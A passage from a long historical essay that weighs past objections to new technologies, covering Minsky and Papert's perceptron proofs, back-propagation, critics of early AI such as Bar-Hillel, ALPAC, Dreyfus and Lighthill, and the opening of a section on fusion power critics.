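Minsky and Papert had a stake in the outcome. Papert admitted to "some hostility" and wrote that part of their drive came from seeing money and effort go into misguided applications of neural networks. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers were trying to get money for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Such motives are a reason to look closely at which tasks the two critics chose and how they described their results, but they don't affect whether a theorem is true.

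### What a single unit cannot compute

The simplest limitation involves a task called exclusive-or, which is to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could do it. Each of the four possible inputs then sets a condition:

| First input | Second input | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ ≥ θ |
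| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first condition makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ, and so is w₁ + w₂. The fourth condition requires the opposite. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) sets out the same four conditions for the reverse task, answering yes when the inputs match.

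The proof assumes that the unit receives the two raw inputs and nothing else. One intermediate unit, now usually called a hidden unit, removes the difficulty:

- The hidden unit h fires when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, which means only when both inputs are on.
- The output unit fires when x₁ + x₂ − 2h ≥ 0.5.

With both inputs off, the output unit's sum is 0. With one on, the sum is 1, and the unit fires. With both on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the unit correctly stays off.

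Specialists knew this well before 1969. Olazaran cites a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that several layers could compute any logical function. Researchers still lacked a general rule for training the intermediate layers. Rosenblatt's full design could already compute exclusive-or, because an association unit connected to both sensors could serve as h.

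### Parity and connectedness

The book's more serious results do apply to the full design. Minsky and Papert defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit. For the Mark 1 it was at most 40. They worked out how high the order must be for a given task, and whether it grows with the size of the retina. The scheme was attractive because the machine built its answer from small pieces of local evidence, and it no longer does so if every useful association unit has to cover most of the picture.

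One of their tasks was parity, deciding whether the number of dark squares is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that on a retina of n squares, at least one association unit must be connected to all n. The argument has three steps:

1. Parity depends on how many squares are dark and not on which ones. If some set of weights works, averaging it over every rearrangement of the squares gives another set that works, and the weighted sum then depends only on the number of dark squares, m.
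2. If no association unit is connected to more than k squares, that sum is a polynomial in m of degree k at most.
3. The sum has to be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. It crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n.

To compute parity on the Mark 1's whole retina, at least one association unit would need 400 connections, ten times the machine's maximum. If each unit fires only when every square in a particular set is dark, parity on just 20 squares takes about a million units, and the largest weight is more than 500,000 times the margin between a yes and a no.

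The other famous task was connectedness, deciding whether everything dark in the picture forms a single piece. Here too the order grows without limit as the retina grows. Minsky and Papert give a short proof for a slightly different restriction, in which each association unit covers only a small patch of the picture. The proof starts with a long figure in two pieces, whose ends are too far apart for any patch to cover both. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both leaves two pieces again. For the machine to be correct on the first three figures, each change made alone must raise the sum past the threshold. Since no patch covers both ends, the two increases add when both ends change, so the sum is higher still and the machine wrongly outputs "connected". This is the exclusive-or contradiction on a larger scale, because the correct output is "connected" only when exactly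 one end has changed.

These proofs assume that the machine has one layer of adjustable weights, that its association units are local, that signals never loop back, and that it must be right about every possible figure. The first three were true of the Mark 1, so Minsky and Papert were criticising a real design, unlike Smalley in his objection about fingers. Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block objected to the fourth in a 1970 reply, quoted by Olazaran, pointing out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Nor can they easily tell which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, so he could accept these failures. The objection is fair for parity, which few users would need, but weaker for connectedness, since Rosenblatt himself had named the closely related figure-and-background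 problem as one of his worst.

Dropping the second assumption changes the result. The 1967 paper gives a formula for any property that depends only on the number of dark squares, and it can be used to test whether that number is odd. For a retina of n squares, n hidden units each connect to every square with weights of 1. Their thresholds are set so that the first fires when at least one square is dark, the second when at least two are, and so on. The units then connect to the output with weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 in turn. If m squares are dark, the first m units fire, and their contributions add up to 1 when m is odd and 0 when it is even. A 400-square retina takes 400 hidden units, fewer than the 512 association units the Mark 1 already had. Global units therefore make practical a task that was hopeless with local ones, provided that someone can find the weights.

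### The guess about more layers

Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert discussed perceptrons with more than one adjustable layer. In a passage that Olazaran reproduces, they saw no reason to suppose the virtues of the simple machine would carry over. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem. O'Toole (2026), who traces the line in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology".

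Minsky and Papert did label their guess about multilayer machines as intuition, but they had good reason to distrust their intuitions on this subject. Papert recalled that although both men knew perceptrons extremely well, they sometimes took years to prove a single conjecture about them, and some conjectures turned out to be seriously flawed. Multilayer machines were harder to analyse, and the two men had not put their guess through any such test.

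Papert's essay also tries to explain why readers didn't separate the theorems from the guess. He blamed a habit in AI of seeking verdicts on whole kinds of machine, which led people to treat results about one class of network as proof that all networks were bad. He pointed out that more than half of the book is about surprising things perceptrons can do, and said that he and Minsky had wanted to understand the machines rather than kill them. Papert had a stake in this account, which he wrote 19 years after the book, and the book itself gave some support to the harsher reading. Its introduction dismisses most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". Jeremy Bernstein, who interviewed Minsky for a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, wrote that the pair had set out to kill the perceptron, or at least to establish its limitations.

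Neural network researchers distinguished between the two claims. Bernard Widrow, an engineer who led a group at Stanford, told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics about machines much simpler than the ones his group was studying. Block complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the "final structure". The confusion therefore seems to have been worst among people further from the work, including some who influenced funding. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official history, in which the whole approach had to be abandoned, took hold because symbolic AI had by then gained institutions, funding and authority. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) discusses how common that version remains in writing about AI.

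### Why the field declined

Two of the three main American groups, Widrow's and a separate one at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had already moved to other work around 1965 or 1966, so the book cannot have started the decline. But Minsky's arguments had been circulating since the late 1950s, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these arguments had an effect. Olazaran describes the book as the final push.

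Funding mattered too. Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, remembered that research money was running out. When the group proposed a mobile robot instead, they needed up to two years to win support from the Pentagon's research agency, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons. But Rosen also said it was "getting harder to do a little more each time", so the lack of money was partly a response to the lack of progress.

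A third explanation, which Papert rejected, is that computers were too weak. He wrote that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s all ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970. One of them was a network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations of the inputs. Papert's argument holds for those first demonstrations, though useful applications needed much larger networks. Weak computers may explain why neural networks stayed unimpressive for so long, but not why nobody in 1965 had a general method for training even a small network with two adjustable layers.

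The people who left gave that missing method as a main reason. Widrow's group had a procedure that worked in small experiments but had no guarantee. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," Widrow said of the search for a general rule. Rosen called the problem "most critical" and said that everybody knew about it. Olazaran did his American interviews in 1989, after a solution had made the problem famous, so hindsight may have sharpened these memories. But Hawkins in 1961, Rosenblatt in 1962 and Nils Nilsson of the SRI group in 1965 had all described the same problem in print, which makes the missing method the best-supported of the four explanations. The shortage of money and Minsky's campaigning then made it harder for anyone to keep looking. Widrow also had more promising work to move to, since his learning rule for single units was already proving useful in radio antennas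 that tune out interference.

### What back-propagation changed

When a multilayer network gives a wrong answer, the trainer knows what the output unit should have done but not what each hidden unit should have done. Hard thresholds make this worse because a slight change to a weight usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the trainer can't tell whether the change was in the right direction.

Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought to wide attention in 1986, replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve. Any small change to a weight now produces a small, calculable change in the error. For a network with a single output, each training step goes as follows:

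1. Run the input forward through the network to get an output o.
2. Calculate an error signal for the output unit: δ_out = (t − o) × the slope of its curve at that point.
3. Pass the signal back to each hidden unit in proportion to its influence on the output: δ_h = w_h × δ_out × the slope of the hidden unit's curve, where w_h is the weight from that unit to the output.
4. Change every weight by η × the error signal of the unit it leads into × the signal it carried.

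With more layers, the third step repeats. Olazaran notes that the method generalises the rule for single-layer networks that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. It has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, because training can stop at weights that are far from the best but that no small change improves. Minsky and Papert had imagined that researchers would find either a powerful theorem that vindicated multilayer networks or a deep reason to rule them out. Researchers instead found a procedure that works well in practice without such a theorem.

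Papert was still unconvinced in 1988. He thought 2,232 presentations was a laborious way to learn exclusive-or. He and Minsky suggested that the new theories might rest "on quicksand", since they relied on toy problems and no analysis showed that the performance would last at realistic sizes. They were right that the analysis was missing, but Papert also said that networks "scale very badly", which later experience contradicted. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI benchmarking, describes deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, as the basis of many of today's most impressive advances.

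### Scoring the theorems and the guess

The proofs belong at the first stage, physical possibility, because a machine that contradicts a theorem is impossible in the strictest sense. The guess about more layers concerned whether the approach would ever produce working machines.

| Objection | Stage | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or from two raw inputs | Physically possible | The four conditions contradict each other | Upheld |
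| One-layer perceptrons of fixed order cannot compute parity or connectedness as the retina grows (1967, 1969) | Physically possible | The proofs stand | Upheld |
| The extension to many layers is sterile (1969) | Works reliably | Multilayer networks underlie much of modern AI | Refuted |
| Neural networks scale very badly (Papert, 1988) | Works reliably | Much larger networks perform far better | Refuted |

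A funder who read *Perceptrons* carefully in 1969 could have concluded from its theorems that it was time to stop paying for bigger single-layer machines and look for a way to train several layers. Only the book's guess that multilayer machines would have similar limits gave a reason to stop funding work on both, and *Perceptrons* asked other researchers to test that guess.

Rosenblatt forecast that machines would recognise faces and translate speech, and descendants of his perceptron now do both. But enlarging the single-layer machine he demonstrated in 1958 would not have been enough, and the remaining steps took decades.

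## Does the objection limit one method or every method? Critics of early AI

Minsky and Papert proved theorems about one-layer machines and then guessed that machines with more layers would have similar limits. A critic without a theorem can generalize this way more easily, because words such as "computer" and "program" cover both existing methods and any that may be invented later. A funder can look for another method if an objection rules out only one, but the sensible course is to stop if it rules out all of them.

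Early AI is good practice for distinguishing objections that limit one method from objections that limit every method. Between 1960 and 1973, a former insider, a government advisory committee, a philosopher and an applied mathematician all said that the field was falling far short of its promises. Some of its leaders had said when they would meet those promises, so both sides' claims can be checked against what happened.

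### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, began working on machine translation at MIT in 1951. When he organised the field's first conference a year later, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers by the end of 1958. Many groups aimed for fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human translator's. Bar-Hillel believed he could show, almost to the standard of a proof, that this was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

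Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a machine would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. His argument runs as follows:

1. Readers choose the playpen at once, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
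2. The story doesn't mention these sizes. A program that examines more of the surrounding text, as the American mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949, still won't find them.
3. The machine must therefore have the knowledge already. Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody could supply it. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", and he called the idea "utterly chimerical".
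4. Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people infer facts as they need them. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

He concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant. Macklovitch (1995) restated the last step, pointing out that the machine must know the sizes and also be able to reason about them.

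The first two steps are about what translation requires, and they apply to any machine. The other two are about how a machine might get the knowledge. Bar-Hillel considered only one method for this, in which people write down facts and rules of inference. The lack of a serious proposal in 1960 could not prove that every imaginable program would fail.

Bar-Hillel had been more careful earlier. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he wrote that full automation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or both. This was a good description of what eventually worked. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable weights, which it learned from text. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.8 trillion bits.

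Even in 1960 Bar-Hillel left open whether machines that could learn might translate well, since he wrote that machines unable to learn would never do so consistently. In 1962 he extended his objection to learning machines. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he called full automation "wholly utopian" and speculation about learning machines premature at best. By that summer he had concluded that a machine that learned by any known principle would not improve translations much.

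Bar-Hillel also warned researchers in 1960 against relying on statistics. A machine that always chose the most frequent rendering would produce smooth sentences, but some would be wrong, and the reader would have few clues to which ones. The danger was real, but statistical methods took over the field from the 1990s, and neural networks replaced the early statistical systems from about 2016. A network trained on enough text picks up patterns that depend on the sizes of boxes and playpens, although nobody enters those sizes as facts. Language models now handle the pen sentence routinely. *REBEAL* (2026), which uses raters' error annotations from machine translation contests, reports that the human reference translations are no longer the best.

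### ALPAC on quality and cost

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting for the three US agencies funding machine translation, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned. Oettinger (1963) had already broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique. But the committee mostly asked whether the machines produced anything worth buying.

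ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reports tests of how well people could read Russian scientific papers that an Air Force system had translated into English. The table compares them with readers of human translations of the same papers.

| Translation | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited by a person | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
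| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited by a person | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The samples the committee printed help explain these results. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets", and another translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

Editing repaired much of the damage that machine translation did in physics, but it also removed most of the saving. Edited machine output cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for staff translators and $33 for outside contractors. A government service that used freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its text to be better. There was also no shortage of translators. The same service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

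A rough calculation that Bar-Hillel had published in 1962 shows why poor translations were so expensive. A human translator charges £2 for a page, and 100 scientists each take six minutes to read it. At £1 an hour their reading costs £10, so the total is £12. If the machine also charges £2 but its output takes twice as long to read, the total is £22. A free machine would save £2 but cost each reader an extra £0.10 in reading time, so the human translator is cheaper when the page has more than 20 readers. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee reached the same threshold of 20 readers from its own figures.

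An objection of this kind depends on the prices and quality of its time, and ALPAC mostly limited its conclusions to that time. It said that there had been no unedited machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out, and it favoured continuing the research "in the name of science". Victor Yngve, who led the MIT group and was the committee's best-known insider witness, largely agreed with it. He accepted that the existing systems served no useful purpose without editing. He was still convinced that full automation would one day be feasible and economical, though how soon was "anybody's guess".

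Many readers took a broader message from the report. Hutchins writes that it ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and persuaded the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation. Hutchins also thinks the committee was too narrow, because it considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian and ignored commerce. The committee also compared general systems, two of them still prototypes, with a 1954 demonstration built for a small set of sentences. One of the prototypes was a forerunner of Systran, which the Air Force adopted in 1970. A rough translation was evidently good enough for some readers who only wanted to know what a document was about.

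### Dreyfus on rules and intuition

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that work on games, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had each succeeded quickly on easy cases and then stagnated. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who got some real results but mistook them for progress towards making gold.

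His explanation was that people don't think the way the programs worked. Programs of the time applied explicit rules to explicit facts and checked possibilities one by one. A strong chess player, Dreyfus argued, first sees which part of the board matters and only then works through moves. A listener likewise uses the situation to ignore most of a sentence's possible meanings without listing them. If a programmer tries to capture this with rules about which facts are relevant, the program needs more rules for deciding when those rules apply, and there is no obvious place to stop.

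The insiders' best-known reply was a chess game. Dreyfus had reported in 1965 that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one of the leading programs, and his opponents took him to mean that computers would never play well. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a new program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Dreyfus said he had only been describing the programs of 1965, which was a reasonable defense, since an objection should be read in light of when it was made. But the game did show that chess programs were improving faster than his talk of stagnation suggested.

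Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, provided a harder test in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second, which no person can do. Dreyfus had good reason to doubt that rules could reproduce the way a master sees the board, but a machine can beat a master without reproducing it. An objection based on how people do a task applies only to machines that have to do it the same way.

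Papert answered Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), an MIT memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He took Dreyfus to be claiming that a mechanical arm run by a digital program could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, and he ridiculed the claim. By the late 1980s a robot at Bell Laboratories was playing a modified version of the game. Papert had found a real weakness, since Dreyfus was at his worst when he told engineers what computers could not do. But refuting the ping-pong argument did not show that written rules could produce common sense.

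Later judgements of Dreyfus have been kinder. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) writes that he expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the 1965 report he thought it largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He names Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, among others, as having reached a similar view. In their 2014 study of famous AI predictions, they credit Dreyfus with being right on many points, despite some overstatement and an unhelpful tone. Muehlhauser also found that AI researchers hardly responded to the report and often misrepresented it when they did. He admits that these judgements are made with hindsight, and he did not publish a detailed analysis of the arguments.

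Muehlhauser also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer", although other passages show that he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Dreyfus was right about those methods. The systems that now recognise faces and translate speech learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules for each situation, which is closer to his account of human skill than to the programs he attacked. But they run on digital computers, so his claim is wrong if it covers all digital computers. A reader in 1965 could have tested this by replacing each "computer" with "computer programmed with explicit rules" and checking whether Dreyfus had given any evidence for the broader claim.

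### Lighthill on combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician best known for his work on fluid dynamics. The Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's academic research, asked him for an outsider's view of AI and published his report in 1973. He approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He thought the work meant to connect the two, on general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs, had been disappointing and had little future as a separate subject.

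He blamed much of the failure on combinatorial explosion. If a program has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, the number of sequences it must examine is

N = bᵈ

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Looking two moves ahead, one for each player, means examining 1,225 sequences, while looking four ahead means about 1.5 million and looking eight ahead means more than two trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can look less than two moves further ahead in the same time. A program that does well on a toy problem with a handful of choices may therefore be useless on a real one, even with much better hardware.

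John McCarthy, the founder of the Stanford AI laboratory, replied that AI was a subject in its own right, the study of how any system can solve problems, and did not need to be justified as a bridge between two other subjects. He also pointed out that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning. Much of their work aimed to avoid it. Chess programs, for example, already skipped moves that could not affect the final choice. At best, this cuts the number of move sequences to examine to about its square root, so the program can look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

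McCarthy was right that the formula applies only to exhaustive search. To rule out every method, Lighthill would have had to show that no shortcut could be good enough, and his only evidence was the disappointing record so far. The most important shortcut came from learning. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. It beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second, because its neural network had learned which moves were worth considering.

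Lighthill was still largely right about the programs he was reviewing. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, most AI researchers had begun to realise by the early to mid-1970s how hard general intelligence would be. Daniel Crevier writes in one of them that the techniques of the 1960s worked only on carefully simplified problems in restricted areas. Danny Hillis, who joined the MIT laboratory as a student in the 1970s, recalled that the methods "didn't seem to work" on larger problems. Based on Lighthill's report, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, then restored funding in the 1980s.

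### The insiders' forecasts

The critics were answering very optimistic forecasts. Herbert Simon gave the most famous ones in a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell in 1958. Simon and Newell had written some of the first AI programs. Irving John Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, also made several forecasts.

| Forecast | Source | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
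| A computer will be world chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1958 | 1968 | Missed; Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Simon and Newell, 1958 | 1968 | Missed; a program settled an open question in algebra, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics value highly | Simon and Newell, 1958 | 1968 | Missed |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | Simon and Newell, 1958 | 1968 | Missed |
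| A really useful artificial brain | Good, 1959 | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Minsky, 1967 | About 1997 | Missed |
| A machine that far surpasses any person intellectually | Good, 1970 | 1984–2004 | Missed |

A computer eventually did what Simon and Newell forecast in chess, but about 30 years later than they predicted.

Some other famous quotations that appear in lists of AI hype are poor evidence of it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Muehlhauser found several reports that Minsky denied saying it. The article also got other facts wrong, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and describing a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor as ready to explore the Moon.

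Muehlhauser's defence of Simon is less convincing. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are able to do every job, because comparative advantage is about which jobs are economical to leave to people. Simon's technical forecast should therefore be read literally, and it was wrong.

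These men also did not speak for the whole field. Most early AI papers gave no timeline. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. Muehlhauser concludes that general AI was over-promised between 1956 and about 1973, mainly by a few prominent people, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

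### Scoring both sides

| Objection | Stage | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation needs knowledge that is not in the text (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Works reliably | Successful systems bring in what they learned from vast amounts of other text | Upheld |
| No imaginable program can interpret the pen sentence (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Shown once | Language models do so | Refuted |
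| Fully automatic, high-quality translation is unattainable altogether (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Works reliably | Human reference translations are no longer the best | Refuted |
| Machine translation costs more than it saves (ALPAC, 1966) | Affordable | True of most uses at the time | Upheld |
| No useful unedited translation in immediate prospect (ALPAC, 1966) | Ready by a date | Rough output soon helped some readers; good translations took decades | Upheld in part |
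| Programs that follow explicit rules will not reach general intelligence (Dreyfus, 1965) | Works reliably | They stalled, and the later advances came from learning | Upheld |
| Digital computers cannot do what human intuition does, read literally (Dreyfus, 1965) | Works reliably | They play champion chess, recognise faces and translate | Refuted |
| Combinatorial explosion defeats the general problem solvers of the day (Lighthill, 1973) | Works reliably | They did not work outside simplified problems | Upheld |
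| General-purpose AI has little future as a subject of its own (Lighthill, 1973) | Works reliably | Single models now do many kinds of task | Refuted |

In most of the table, the critics were right about the methods and dates of their time and wrong about machines in general. Bar-Hillel is an exception on both counts. His general claim that no machine could translate well without knowledge of the world has held up. In 1960 he also thought that a machine working with a human editor could soon compete commercially with ordinary translators, but by 1962 he conceded that no such partnership was economic.

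Critics of early AI were often right about what a task required, and later researchers had to meet those requirements. But when the critics said that no machine could ever meet them, they were considering only the methods known at the time, which did not include the one that eventually worked.

A funder in the 1960s could have found the distinction in the remarks of an insider, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon said that translation and pattern recognition "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". He imagined one in which no single component had a simple, describable function, and said that inventing it might take "very penetrating insights". Two years later he called simulated networks of nerve cells an important line of research with a long-range future, but he did not expect spectacular results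 from them for a decade or two.

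## Would it work, and would anyone buy it? The case of controlled fusion

ALPAC asked whether anyone should pay for machine translation, and mostly left open whether it might one day be good. Most critics of fusion power similarly granted that physicists might eventually get more energy out of a fusion reaction than they put in. They doubted that engineers could turn the reaction into a dependable power station, or that any electricity company would buy one. Fusion has since had several laboratory successes, but nobody has built a fusion power station.

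### How a fusion plant would make electricity

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. The easiest reaction to start combines two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. It produces a helium nucleus and a neutron, which share 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The neutron carries 14.1 MeV, according to the National Academies' *Controlled Nuclear Fusion*, which is 80% of the total. The reason is that the two particles fly apart with equal and opposite momentum p, and a particle of mass m then has the energy

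E = p² / 2m

The helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as the neutron, so it gets a quarter as much energy, or one fifth of the total.

Neutrons have no electric charge, so a magnetic field cannot hold them. They pass through the wall around the fuel and slow down in a thick layer behind it, called the blanket, where their energy becomes heat to make steam. Almost no tritium exists in nature, so the blanket also contains lithium, which the neutrons turn into tritium. The helium, which carries a fifth of the energy, is charged, so it stays in the fuel and keeps it hot. Its energy eventually reaches the inner surfaces of the machine as heat.

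The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose electrons and nuclei. The leading machine for holding it is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls. The main alternative fires lasers at a small fuel pellet, which implodes and burns before it can fly apart.

Fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel to heat it. A power plant must also generate the electricity for its own heaters. If a fraction e of the plant's heat becomes electricity, and a fraction h of the heaters' electricity reaches the fuel, the plant covers its heating when

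Q = 1 / (e × h) − 1

With e at 40% and h at 50%, Q has to be 4 for the plant to generate enough electricity to run its own heating. For heating to use only a fifth of the plant's output, Q has to be 24, not counting the electricity for pumps and refrigeration. A headline about "net energy" usually means that Q has passed 1.

### The early dates

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. According to an article in the San Diego Reader, four American groups were racing in February 1979 to be the first to control a fusion reaction, and nearly everyone involved expected the race to be over by 1981. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration power plant around 2000.

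Bhabha's forecast and the 1979 one are vague because neither defined "control". The 1980 target is much clearer, and it was in force when a prominent insider turned against the programme.

### Lidsky on a reactor nobody wants

Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, had worked on fusion for about 20 years when he published *The Trouble with Fusion* in October 1983. The most detailed reply to the critics is *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999) by Weston Stacey, a fusion engineer at Georgia Tech. Stacey quotes and answers Lidsky at length, although he misdates the article to 1981.

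Lidsky thought the programme might well reach its scientific goal, and said that this would be a triumph. But he also wrote, "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." He objected to the choice of deuterium and tritium as fuel. Their reaction releases neutrons that damage the structure and make it radioactive, so the plasma needs a thick blanket and a shield around it. The superconducting magnets, which must be kept extremely cold, have to go outside both. This makes the machine large, complicated and difficult for people to enter for repairs.

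He supported this by adding up the layers, from the centre of the plasma tube outwards. Stacey did the same sum 16 years later.

| Layer | Lidsky, 1983 | Stacey, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the plasma chamber | 3 m | 1–1.5 m |
| Blanket | 0.5–1 m | 0.5 m |
| Shield | 0.5–1 m | 0.5–1 m |
| Magnet | 1 m | 1 m |
| Smallest total | 5 m | 3–4 m |

Most of the disagreement is about the plasma. Stacey relied on "advanced tokamak" operation, in which controlling the plasma's internal structure lets a smaller machine hold its heat. The outer layers hardly changed, because they depend on how far neutrons travel through matter.

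Lidsky described the drawbacks of deuterium and tritium fairly, but Stacey made a strong case against his alternative, which was to look for a reaction that produces few or no neutrons. At the same pressure, other fuels release 50 to 100 times less power per cubic metre than deuterium and tritium, so the plasma would have to be far larger or the pressure far higher. The heat problem would also be worse, because without neutrons to carry energy through the wall, up to five times as much heat would land on its surface.

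### The letters of March 1997

In 1997 the magazine Physics Today printed letters from three more critics under the heading *Insurmountable Engineering Problems Seen as Ruling Out 'Fusion Power to the People'*. William Parkins had spent his career developing fission reactors, which split heavy atoms instead of joining light ones. James Krumhansl was a materials physicist at Cornell University. Chauncey Starr had been president of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research arm of the American electricity companies, so he came closest to representing the potential buyers of fusion plants.

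Parkins conceded that the physics "may eventually be made to work in principle", but his main argument was about heat. In a fission reactor, water flows between the fuel rods and collects heat throughout the core. Pipes cannot run through a plasma, so a fusion reactor has to collect its heat from outside. A wall can take only so much heat per square metre, so Parkins argued that a useful amount of power would need an enormous wall. He knew that the blanket absorbs much of the energy, but said that each square metre of wall would need one to two cubic metres of expensive blanket and shield. He expected the capital cost alone to make fusion electricity several times as expensive as electricity from existing plants.

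He also objected that neutrons would make the vacuum vessel swell and turn brittle, and that no utility would accept having to replace such a huge radioactive component. The vessel would be at least 15 metres across, with hundreds of joints under changing thermal stress. He said it would leak, and operators would have to find and mend the leaks by remote control.

Krumhansl's letter was less absolute. He complained that the United States knew far too little about how materials behave in a fusion reactor, and wanted about a third of the fusion budget spent on finding out. Starr argued from the history of fission, whose early designs had also looked good on paper. Serious problems with corrosion, damaged materials and safety systems appeared only when engineers built practical plants. EPRI had run a fusion programme in the 1970s and ended it when its staff concluded that the known designs could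 not meet the basic requirements of a commercial plant.

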